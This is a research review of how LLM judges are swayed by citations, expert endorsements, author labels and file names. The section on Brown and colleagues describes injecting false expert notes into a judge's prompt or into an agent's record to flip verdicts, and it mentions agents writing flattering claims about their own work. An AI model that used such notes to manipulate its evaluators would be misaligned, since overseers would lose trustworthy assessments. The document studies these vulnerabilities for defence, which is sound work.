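In general knowledge, the effect for Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 1.35 standard deviations (0.8 is conventionally considered large). Khurana and colleagues suggest that law was resistant because legal citations have a distinctive form. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate on legal claims was 7% with a legal citation and 36% with a citation from another field.

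This offers little reassurance to operators of models that judge legal answers. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) compared legal with medical questions and found that models benefited reliably from verified medical sources but had trouble telling useful legal citations from misleading ones. The models tended to rely too much on authoritative but false references that contradicted their internal knowledge, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Whether a legal source applies depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the rank of the court, none of which a model can infer from the form of a citation.

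The prestige of the cited venue hardly mattered. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four prestige tiers, and no model's error rate under fabricated citations differed by more than 3.7 points between tiers. The rates did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. The year of publication and the region suggested by the author's surname also made little difference.

The wording around the citation mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to [source]" was the riskiest or second-riskiest format for five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year was the safest for six of the seven.

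AuthorityBench measures how models handle claims. Its models do not compare two answers or give scores, so an increase of 22 points on true claims does not predict 22 extra verdicts in 100. The task is somewhat closer to scoring a single answer than to pairwise comparison. The results are mainly useful for deciding what to test first. The presence of a citation and its place in the sentence deserve more test prompts than the name of the journal, and a test should include real citations, since these also changed the models' responses.

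### Separating the reference from length and tone

Adding a reference also makes an answer longer and can make it sound more scholarly. Judges may react to the length or tone regardless of which source is cited. In the bird example, the Mandela quotation and its attribution are about four times as long as the 13-word answer.

Lukassen and colleagues ran two other relevant tests. In the first, the neutral note about software engineers changed at most 2 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for their 2026 text-writing judges, so extra text somewhere in the prompt cannot explain the effect of references. In the second, GPT-4-Turbo padded the better answer with redundant sentences, and the same judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. Adding invented references to the better answer lowered their median accuracy from 67% to 31%.

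References thus seem to affect verdicts more than padding does, but the padding test used mathematics and science questions on which the better answer was usually obvious. The references were added to closer pairs, where any change has more influence. The ranking of the formats also doesn't show whether references do more than add length. Quotations are long and links are short, so length could explain why links affect verdicts least, but the quotations may also be the least believable references.

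A cleaner test would give each answer three versions: the original, one with a parenthesis of filler, and one with a reference of the same length. The filler could be a remark that repeats the answer without naming a source. If P is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the answer, the total effect splits into two parts:

P(reference) − P(original) = [P(filler) − P(original)] + [P(reference) − P(filler)]

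The first bracket is the effect of length, and the second is the effect of the reference. Suppose a judge picks the original answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, the version with filler in 55, and the version with the reference in 35. The version with the reference then wins 25 fewer comparisons than the original, 5 because of length and 20 because of the reference.

To control for tone as well, the experimenter can write each answer in a plain and a scholarly style, then add the invented reference to both. If the plain answer loses 20 verdicts when the reference is added and the scholarly one loses 5, the penalty depends largely on whether the reference suits the style. Repeating the test with real references would show whether the judge reacts to fabrication or to references in general.

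### When a judge should reward references

Some tasks require sources. In Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, four open models judged 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, and the prompt told them to consider the appropriate use of citations. Rather than adding references, Hou and colleagues used a regression to estimate how existing ones related to the verdict, holding length and differences in content constant. They measured the diversity of an answer's sources as

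H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give H = 2, and four citations to the same paper give H = 0.

When an answer's lead in diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being chosen rose by 5 to 8 percentage points with the models and by 2 with human researchers. A larger number of citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points with the researchers and by 13 with Skywork-Critic, a model trained for judging, and had no significant effect with two of the other models. These are correlations, but they show that judges favour answers that draw on several sources when the task is built around sources, so they do not disfavour references in every task.

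Unlike the researchers, the models could not open the cited papers. A model that rewards diverse sources without reading them would also reward four invented papers over one real one. If an operator wants the judge to reward references, the judge needs some way to check them.

A judge can make some checks without a search. It can compare the citations in the text with the reference list, and in a smaller set of 169 comparisons, human experts marked answers down when the two did not match. The judge can also notice a title that has nothing to do with the claim.

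A judge with search could first look for the source and compare its author, title and year with the reference. It would then have to open the source and find the passage that supports the claim, because a real paper on another subject would pass the first check. For legal sources, it would also have to check that the ruling still holds and applies in the right jurisdiction. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since many books and older articles are not freely available online. The judge should treat a reference it cannot find as unverified and evaluate the rest of the answer on its merits.

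## Claims that an expert wrote or approved the answer

A claim that an expert wrote or checked an answer is harder to verify than a reference, which a judge with a search tool can open and read, because the claim usually comes without a name or a document. A label saying that an expert wrote the answer sways some judges noticeably and others hardly at all. But a false note saying that an expert reached the opposite verdict can overturn about a quarter of a judge's correct verdicts, even when the judge can inspect the work itself.

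### The order expert, human, AI, unknown

Marioriyad and colleagues drew 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt attributed each text to "a human expert in the field", a human author, a large language model or "an unknown source". The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received every pair twice, the second time with the labels swapped.

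The table gives the verdict shift rate for each comparison in the study, including GPT-4o's 18 points for the expert label. A positive number means the judge favoured the label named first.

| Labels compared | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
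| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over AI | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| AI over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges trust experts most, then humans, then AI, then unknown sources. Every number in the table fits that order, but many are too small to count as evidence on their own.

A shift of 5 points on 100 pairs means that 5 more verdicts moved towards the label than away from it. The evidence is strongest if 5 moved towards it and none moved away. Even then, if the label had no effect and each changed verdict was equally likely to go in either direction, all 5 would go the same way 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit, so a shift of 5 points or fewer on 100 pairs is not statistically significant, and this covers all four results for AI over unknown. A shift of 6 is significant only if no verdict moved away from the label,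 and a shift of 7 only if at most one did, but the paper does not give those counts.

If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the margin of error for the larger shifts is 11 to 14 points. The expert label's 18-point shift exceeds that margin, as do the three largest shifts for stories. The successor paper, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested labels for the author's gender in the same way and recorded shifts between −6 and +4 points, even though it found no systematic preference. Most of the small shifts in the table are of that size, so they may not reflect a preference either.

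The evidence that an expert label sways judges more than a human label is also weaker than it looks. No judge in the study saw the two labels side by side. The ranking comes from separate comparisons with "unknown", which gave 18 points for the expert label and 7 for the human label. The 11-point difference is well within the combined margin of error.

Some combinations of labels apparently also changed how strongly Gemini favoured the first position, an effect that the verdict shift rate does not measure. With the same stories in the same order, Gemini chose the first story in 82% of comparisons on average when the labels were "human" and "unknown", but in only 56% when they were "AI" and "unknown". If a label only made its own story more or less attractive, swapping the labels should roughly cancel that out, and the two averages should be close. The study does not explain the difference.

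*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the comparison of "human" and "AI" labels to six judges, and on stories all six favoured the human label, by 7 to 45 points. The paper reports comparisons with "unknown" for only two judges, and its expert-label result for GPT-4o is the same 18 points. The evidence for the top of the order therefore still comes from 100 questions and one judge, released in 2024.

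### Educated and uneducated authors

The same paper labelled one author "educated" and the other "uneducated", and these labels had much larger effects. On stories, the shift towards the educated author was 74 points for Qwen3-235B, 65 for Claude 3 Haiku, 46 for Llama 3.3 70B, 35 for Gemma 3 27B, 19 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 8 for GPT-4o. At least 74 of Qwen's 100 verdicts must have changed when only the labels differed, but few of its explanations mentioned them.

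These numbers do not show that a judge gives more credit to education than to expertise, because "uneducated" is a reason to doubt an author's ability and "unknown" is not. The experiment also did not compare "educated" or "uneducated" with a neutral label, so the judge could be favoring the educated author, penalizing the uneducated one, or both.

### Comments in computer code

Programs allow a cleaner test, because a program either does its task or doesn't. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 problems from a contest for beginners for each of five programming languages, and found one correct and one incorrect program for each problem. They deleted the existing comments (notes that a computer skips when it runs a program) and added one of their own at the top. The judge read the task and the program, reasoned step by step, and declared the program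 correct or incorrect.

One paper's first example is a program meant to count the prime numbers up to 300. By mistake, it tests whether each number is divisible by 1, so it rejects every number and prints 0. The language model judge called the program incorrect, but called it correct when a comment credited it to a "code expert".

Such reversals were rare. The next table shows how many percentage points more often the judge called C++, Python, Java and JavaScript programs correct after each kind of comment. These differences are new calculations from the published results.

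| Comment | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash, incorrect programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An expert wrote this | +1.5 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| A beginner wrote this | −5.5 | −6.0 | −3.4 | −3.8 |
| "Correct code" | +6.5 | +11.5 | +8.5 | +10.0 |

Each average covers 800 programs, so the margin of error is roughly 3 to 5 points if the runs are treated as independent. The effect of the expert comment is too small to distinguish from zero for either judge. The beginner comment had a larger effect. One plausible reason is that judges score code by default as if a competent programmer wrote it, so calling the author an expert changes the score less than calling the author a beginner.

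The comment "correct code" names no author or authority, yet it had the largest effect on these two judges, several times that of a claim about who wrote the code. It lowered accuracy on incorrect programs more than it raised accuracy on correct ones. GPT-4o already accepted 84% to 90% of the correct programs, which left little room for improvement, but it rejected only about 60% of the incorrect ones.

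### Endorsements of wrong answers

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added statements of authority to wrong answers. In one example, a Harvard chemistry professor supports the answer that the symbol Na stands for nitrogen. They call the added text both authority statements and references, so their results may combine the effects of endorsements and citations.

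On exam questions with ten options each, the average accuracy of five judges fell by 14 points in mathematics, 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology. On pairs of answers from four preference datasets, their average accuracy changed by between −1 and +2 points for three datasets and rose from 66% to 74% for the fourth, Emerton-DPO.

The number of options could explain part of this contrast. Suppose an expert is right 60% of the time. With two answers, the expert's endorsement makes the endorsed answer 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely, relative to the other one, as it was before. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the factor is 0.6/(0.4/9) = 13.5. The endorsement is therefore much stronger evidence on an exam question, and a judge that took the statement as honest would be right to give it more weight there. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges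 defer more on technical questions because they are less confident about them. This fits the results of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which answered 94% of the mathematics questions correctly without the statement and still 91% with it.

The rise in accuracy on Emerton-DPO is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt the judge to check the answers more thoroughly. If that were the main effect, accuracy should rise most on exam questions, where a judge can often work out the answer itself, but it fell on those questions.

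The size of the rise is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy without a cue separately for each of the four biases they studied, and the averages on Emerton-DPO were 73%, 66%, 69% and 75%. The authority test happened to start from the lowest of these, and the 74% reached with the cue is within their range. For GPT-4o alone, accuracy ranged from 66% to 80% without a cue and was also 80% with the authority statement. The falls on exam questions are better supported, because in every subject average accuracy with the statement was lower than all four averages without a cue, though only by a point in psychology.

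Chance is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. On Emerton-DPO, GPT-4o changed 14% of its verdicts when the statement was present and gained 14 points of accuracy, so practically every change went from the wrong answer to the right one. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions. Distrust of the statement would produce this pattern, as it apparently did for most judges when Lukassen and colleagues attached an invented reference to the worse answer. Wang and colleagues never attached a statement to a right answer, so their experiment does not show whether judges checked the answers carefully or simply distrusted the statement.

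### How the endorser's rank matters

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the rank of the person endorsing an answer. They took multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine and added one line, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. Each question appeared once without an endorsement and twice for each of four ranks, once with the right answer endorsed and once with a wrong one. They tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which answered the questions themselves instead of judging other models' answers.

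The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model answered 54% correctly without an endorsement. The last column is a new calculation that subtracts the effect of endorsing a wrong answer from the effect of endorsing the right one. This removes any effect of merely adding a line to the question.

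| Endorser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-year medical student | −13 | −2 | −11 |
| Third-year medical student | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Chief medical resident | +12 | −9 | 21 |
| Board-certified physician | +38 | −36 | 74 |

The effect increases with rank, but less steadily than Mammen and colleagues describe, because most of the increase comes at the last step, from resident to physician. For the first-year student the effect is negative, meaning the model did worse when the student was right than when the student was wrong. (The text of the paper describes the student's effect on right answers as "near zero", but its table gives −13 points.) Two other models behaved similarly, with differences of −12 for the first-year student and 46 for the physician in Qwen2.5 14B, and −11 and 50 in Gemma 2 9B. All three seem to treat a beginner's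 choice as weak evidence against an answer, much as the code judges marked down programs with a beginner's comment.

A wrong endorsement from a physician also made DeepSeek-R1 more certain of its answers. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the options, fell by 0.26. An operator who uses low confidence to find doubtful verdicts could therefore miss these errors.

Deferring to the physician can still be a good policy. The model answered about 92% of questions correctly when the physician was right and 19% when the physician was wrong. Over many questions, it does better with the physician's opinion than without it if the physician is right more than about 48% of the time:

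(0.54 − 0.19) / (0.92 − 0.19) ≈ 0.48

Real physicians should meet that standard on medical exam questions. The danger comes from invented endorsements and from honest endorsements of wrong answers.

Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but their method does not support this well. To avoid random variation, they read the answer directly from the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first. Without any endorsement, Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered only 26% of the MedQA questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how susceptible a reasoning model is when it works through a question before answering.

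### A false note to judges with tools

The models in these experiments could only read the prompt, but Brown and colleagues gave four judges tools for inspecting an agent's work, for example by running its code, querying its database or opening the web pages it cited. The judges evaluated about 980 agent runs from five datasets, first as normal and then with a note in the system prompt claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

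The table shows the harmful flip rate, with the counts in brackets.

| Agent's task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Databases | 48% (29 of 61) | 26% (15 of 57) | 77% (36 of 47) | 48% (22 of 46) |
| File management | 40% (43 of 107) | 10% (10 of 97) | 57% (43 of 76) | 29% (25 of 86) |
| Web research | 36% (41 of 113) | 27% (30 of 110) | 14% (15 of 107) | 6% (7 of 109) |
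| Command-line work | 39% (28 of 71) | 18% (13 of 74) | 33% (28 of 85) | 14% (13 of 93) |
| Fixing software bugs | 37% (146 of 395) | 3% (10 of 393) | 12% (47 of 392) | 36% (129 of 357) |
| All runs | 38% (287 of 747) | 11% (78 of 731) | 24% (169 of 707) | 28% (196 of 691) |

The figure of "up to 40%" of correct verdicts in the paper's summary matches the average for Opus 4.7 when each dataset counts equally. Some individual results are higher. The highest is 77%, for Qwen on databases, but it comes from only 47 runs and has a margin of error of about 12 points.

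Without a note, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76%. If an attacker could add the note only where it was false, Opus's accuracy would drop to 47%, the lowest of the four. GPT-OSS would fall from 71% to 51%, Qwen from 72% to 55% and Sonnet from 75% to 67%. To do this much damage, an attacker would need to know which verdicts were right. A note that contradicted every verdict still lowered accuracy to 62% for Opus, 63% for GPT-OSS and 68% for Qwen, while Sonnet stayed at 75%. The effect was smaller because some of the flips were corrections.

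Sonnet was both the judge and the agent in the command-line and bug-fixing runs, and Brown and colleagues point out that a judge may favour work by its own model. That could explain why Sonnet kept its verdicts when the note labelled successful work a failure, but not its low flip rate on file management, where other models had done the work.

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges resist the note better when the work is easier to check, as with software fixes that come with tests. Their results only partly support this. Sonnet and Qwen changed far fewer correct verdicts on software bugs than on file management, but Opus changed only slightly fewer, and GPT-OSS changed more.

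Some verdicts would have flipped if the judge had simply been asked again. Comparing the expert's confident note with a much weaker one helps separate the note's effect from these chance flips. Brown and colleagues also tested a remark by someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent might not have finished. This remark flipped 8% of correct verdicts across all judges and runs, while the expert's note flipped 26%. Chance flips should be about equally common in both tests, so the stronger wording must account for most of the 18-point difference. The 8% is harder to interpret because it includes chance flips.

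### Wording, source, certainty and placement

To find out which parts of the note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a task with finer gradations than pass or fail. The judge examined runs in which the agent had failed and went through a list of seven or nine kinds of error, marking each as present or absent. The note claimed that the errors on the list were present. If the judge marks u errors without the note and c errors with it, out of N on the list, the effect is

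(c − u) / (N − u)

If a judge accepts 2 of 7 errors without the note and 5 with it, the note has led it to accept 3 of the other 5, an effect of 60%. The table shows the average effect over three datasets for each version of the note.

| What was varied | Version | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | States that the run has the errors | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat the run as having them | 46% |
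| | Asks the judge to check for them (two versions) | 22% and 24% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source named | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language model judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Placement | System prompt | 77% |
| | User message at the end | 66% |
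| | One line at the end of the agent's record | 43% |
| | Five lines spread through the record | 34% |
| | Twenty-five lines spread through the record | 42% |

Percentages can be compared only within a group, because the basic sentence differed between groups. For instance, the notes about wording all named a senior domain expert, while the notes about certainty all named an automated checker.

Most of the effect came from the statement of fact. A note with no source still had an effect of 62%, and attributing it to an expert added 18 points. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. The results for code were similar, in that "correct code" swayed the judges and a comment about an expert author hardly did. Naming an authority seems to strengthen a claim that would be persuasive anyway, but to have little influence without one.

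Attributing the note to an earlier language model judge made it less persuasive than leaving the source out. The attributed note also used the verb "identified" instead of "pre-tagged", so the source may not explain the whole gap. The 38% effect still matters to operators who use one model to screen work for another, since the second judge will tend to repeat the first one's findings.

A line in the agent's record moved the judge about half as much as the same line in the system prompt, and repeating it 25 times made no difference. An agent that writes flattering claims about its own work into its record can therefore still influence the judge, but less than an operator who puts a mistaken note in the instructions.

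These percentages measure how much the judge's assessments changed, not how often it was wrong. All the runs had failed, so some of the errors the judge added may have been real, and no independent check could determine which. The experiment also covers only one judge, the one that changed the fewest correct verdicts in the main test.

### False claims of failure and of success

A note can contain a false claim that good work failed or that bad work succeeded. Brown and colleagues found that false claims of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false claims of success on four of the five datasets: 61% versus 34% on databases, 50% versus 18% on file management, 53% versus 14% on web research, and 28% versus 5% on command-line work.

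Software bugs were the exception, with 21% for false claims of failure and 36% for false claims of success. Brown and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The judges may have seen these widely used problems during training, and the agents' records contained passed tests, which are hard to dispute. Without this dataset, all four judges were more easily persuaded that good work had failed than that bad work had succeeded.

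The task may contribute to this asymmetry. A judge can fail a run over one unmet requirement but has to find every requirement met to pass it. A claim of failure therefore needs less support, and a judge that looks for a defect can usually find something debatable. In one web research task, an agent had to identify five musical instruments in a museum. It called one a huqin, while the museum's title was erhu, a type of huqin. Without a note, the judge mentioned the difference and passed the work in two of three runs. With a note claiming failure, it noticed the same difference, called the identification incorrect and failed the work all three times.

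For an operator, a first screening that wrongly reports failures is therefore more dangerous than one that wrongly reports successes, at least outside software repair, because the judge that should catch the false alarms will confirm many of them.

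## Labels that name a model or say a human or an AI wrote the text

A label such as "written by GPT-4" or "written by a human" has a modest average effect on the scores of recent judges, but the effect depends heavily on the text. The same label can raise one document's score and lower another's.

### Early tests of model names

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the first test in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. In their benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models answered 50 questions and then judged one another's answers in pairs. The judges saw each pair in both orders, first under aliases such as "System Star" and "System Square", then under the models' real names.

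Koo and colleagues counted how often a judge chose the same position after the two answers were swapped, which means that it followed position and ignored the text. GPT-4 did this in 23% of pairs under aliases and in 79% under real names. For Vicuna, a small open model, the figure fell from 49% to 32%. The names clearly affected the judges' choices, but the count doesn't show which names helped or harmed an answer. A judge that always preferred the more famous name would choose the same answer in both orders, so it would score zero on this measure and look unbiased. Koo and colleagues concede that the measure is hard to interpret alone and that random names, which they did not test, might have a similar effect.

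Swapping the labels avoids this problem. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three then judged the 30 posts without labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels that rotated the names, so that every post appeared once under each name.

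Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own post as the best of three in 47% of votes when the posts had no labels. It chose its own post in 60% of votes when that post was labeled Claude, 54% when it was labeled ChatGPT, and 18% when it was labeled Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its own post in 45% of votes without labels, 11% when that post was labeled Gemini, and 51% when it was labeled Claude. ChatGPT-4o's votes for its own posts fell from 50% to about 26% when those posts were labeled Gemini.

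The Claude label thus helped a text and the Gemini label harmed it, even when Gemini was the judge. In one of the false-label conditions, Gemini gave most of its votes to posts labelled Claude, and Claude gave most of its votes to posts labelled ChatGPT. This contradicts Saraf and colleagues' claim that judges in that condition favoured whatever they took for their own work.

The largest swing in votes was about 50 percentage points. When the judges instead rated each post from 0 to 10, the labels changed the ratings by at most 1.2 points. Ratings for informativeness changed the most, while those for conciseness hardly changed.

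Ten titles are a small sample, and the paper reports no significance tests. The vote shares for the three posts must add up to 100%, so extra votes for Claude lower the others' combined share even if the judges have no bias against them. The results contrast with the CALM benchmark, where model names had a small effect, about 4 verdicts in 100 beyond chance.

### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

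When labels use real model names, it is unclear whether a judge favours itself or a model with a good reputation. Writing style can also confound the results, because judges often prefer their own text, or AI text in general, even without a label. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found this for stories. A judge that recognises its own phrasing might also realise that a label is false.

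Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided both problems by having their judges evaluate something no model had written. They started with 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each of ten models picked 20 constraints as the most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

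Every sentence came from the same pool, so word choice and sentence structure could not reveal who had made a selection. But the models' choices differed enough that a simple statistical classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than those of others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most other judges also gave its selections high scores. To separate self-preference from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

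score = β₀ + β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own) + judge's leniency + selecting model's quality + quality of this selection

The coefficient β measures the self-preference that remains after the other terms account for how generous each judge is and how good each selection is. With all ten judges included, β was 0.18. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores and barely distinguished between selections. Without those two, β was 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

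That result applies to the judges as a group. When the regression had a separate β for each judge, the interval for the average across all ten was −0.08 to 0.44, and the individual values varied widely. Some judges may still favour their own selections while others disfavour them.

To test labels, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one its own and one from another model. The prompt then described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The label "your own" raised the average score by 0.43 points over the other label. Who had really made the selection did not matter, as judges who saw the label "your own" gave an average of 4.92 to selections they had really made and 4.91 to those of other models.

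The table shows how far each label moved the average score from the score without a label. The last column is a new calculation.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
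| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher scores with the label "your own" than with the other label. For six of them, "your own" raised scores relative to the unlabelled prompt and the other label lowered them. The difference between the two labels is more reliable than the size or direction of each label's effect relative to the unlabelled prompt. Only the labelled prompts described the selection as the constraints considered most useful for a story, and this description may also have affected scores.

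Chae and colleagues also found the effect outside story constraints, when they repeated the test with 90 research proposals. The ten models wrote the proposals, and a model outside the group rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

This matters when a system asks a model to grade and improve its own draft, because the prompt usually tells the model that it wrote the draft.

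### Six names for the same file

Popov tested a less conspicuous label, the file name. He used four texts of his own that had never been online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an answer to an economics exam question and an excerpt from an unfinished popular book. He chose them partly because they were not very good, which left room for scores to rise.

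Each text appeared under six file names: "Document.md", and the same name with "from_Sergey", "from_Chen", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" or "from_Gemini" added. The judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had to rate the writing quality from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and return only the number. Popov ran every combination of text, name and judge 152 times, producing 10,944 scores for about $36.

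The next table shows the average change in score compared with the plain name "Document.md". These figures are new calculations from the contrasts Popov published.

| Name in the file name | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The judge's own model family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| The two rival families (average) | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

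Most of these shifts are between 0.1 and 0.3 points. Human names raised scores from all three judges. AI names lowered scores from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon but raised scores from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Popov concludes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 on average prefers texts with an AI name to texts with a human one, but he compares the AI names with the average of "Sergey" and the plain file name. In the table, the AI names and "Sergey" gained the same amount over the plain file name, about 0.25 points, so this judge seems to prefer files with any name in them, human or AI, to files with none.

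A shift of 0.1 or 0.2 is small on a ten-point scale, but all the judges' scores lay between 2.5 and 6.8. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a score of 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8 in 76% of its replies. An average gain of 0.13 from such a judge could mean that 10 runs in 100 rose from 4.5 to 5.8 while the other 90 stayed the same. If the pass mark were 5, those 10 runs would change from a fail to a pass.

### How an average near zero can hide large effects

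The averages in the table combine four documents. Popov also reports how each judge's scores changed, document by document, when the file carried the name of the judge's own family instead of a rival's:

| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book excerpt | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Chess overview | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
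| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5's average was only −0.10 because its losses and gain nearly cancelled. The name Claude lowered the book excerpt's score by more than half a point and raised the exam answer's by three quarters of a point. Gemini 4 Argon's scores were steady in this comparison but not when "Chen" replaced "Sergey", which raised the exam answer's score by 0.24 and lowered the book excerpt's by 0.35, for an average of −0.05.

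The largest score difference between two file names on the same document was 0.39 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, all on the book excerpt. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average scores for its best and worst documents were only 1.9 points apart, so changing the file name alone could make a difference almost half that large.

A simple formula makes the cancellation explicit. The average score for document d under label l is

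s(d, l) = q(d) + a(l) + b(d, l)

Here q(d) is the document's score regardless of label, a(l) is the label's effect on every document, and b(d, l) is its extra effect on this document. Averaging the label's effect over many documents leaves only a(l), because the b terms sum to zero. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judges text labelled with its own family's name, a is about −0.10, while b ranges from −0.46 on the book excerpt to +0.85 on the exam answer. A person who submits one document gets a score shifted by both a and b.

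Popov calculated what share of the label-related variance comes from a, the persistent part. With standard deviations of 0.11 for the persistent part and 0.22 for the document-specific part, the share for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is roughly

0.11² / (0.11² + 0.22²) = 0.20

The share was 57% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 62% for Gemini 4 Argon. Subtracting a judge's average bias from every score would remove most of the problem for those two judges but very little of it for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

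The many repetitions make the result for each document precise, but the experiment still covers only four documents. Popov's 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5's average of −0.10 runs from −0.14 to −0.06, which is correct for these four. Treating them as a sample of all the documents a judge might see widens the interval to about −1.1 to +0.9. The experiment shows that the effect varies between documents, but it cannot predict the average for other documents.

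To find these effects, an operator has to score the same document several times under each label and examine each document separately. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores for one text under one name usually stayed within about 0.6 points of their average. With that much variation, about 20 runs per label give a margin of error of 0.2 points on the difference between two labels. A single run per label would not reliably show even a half-point shift.

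### Ninety AI-written texts

Four texts by one author could be unusual, so Popov ran a second study on texts written by AI. He wrote 30 briefs for academic texts, general essays and reports, on subjects from eigenvalues to a Spanish road trip, and had a model from each of the three families write a text for every brief. The same three judges each scored every one of the 90 texts 12 times under each of eight file names (the earlier six plus "v2" and "from_Catherine"), giving 25,920 scores.

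All three judges now scored text lower under an AI name than under a human name, by 0.11 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.13 for Gemini 4 Argon. Two of the judges did so on all 30 briefs. This is the most consistent label effect in the paper, but it is small.

Under the plain file name, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's text 0.34 points higher than other text and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. These differences are larger than the average effect of the labels, and renaming the files would not remove them. Labeling text from the judge's family with that family's name, instead of a rival's, added 0.16 points with Gemini 4 Argon and only 0.02 with each of the other judges.

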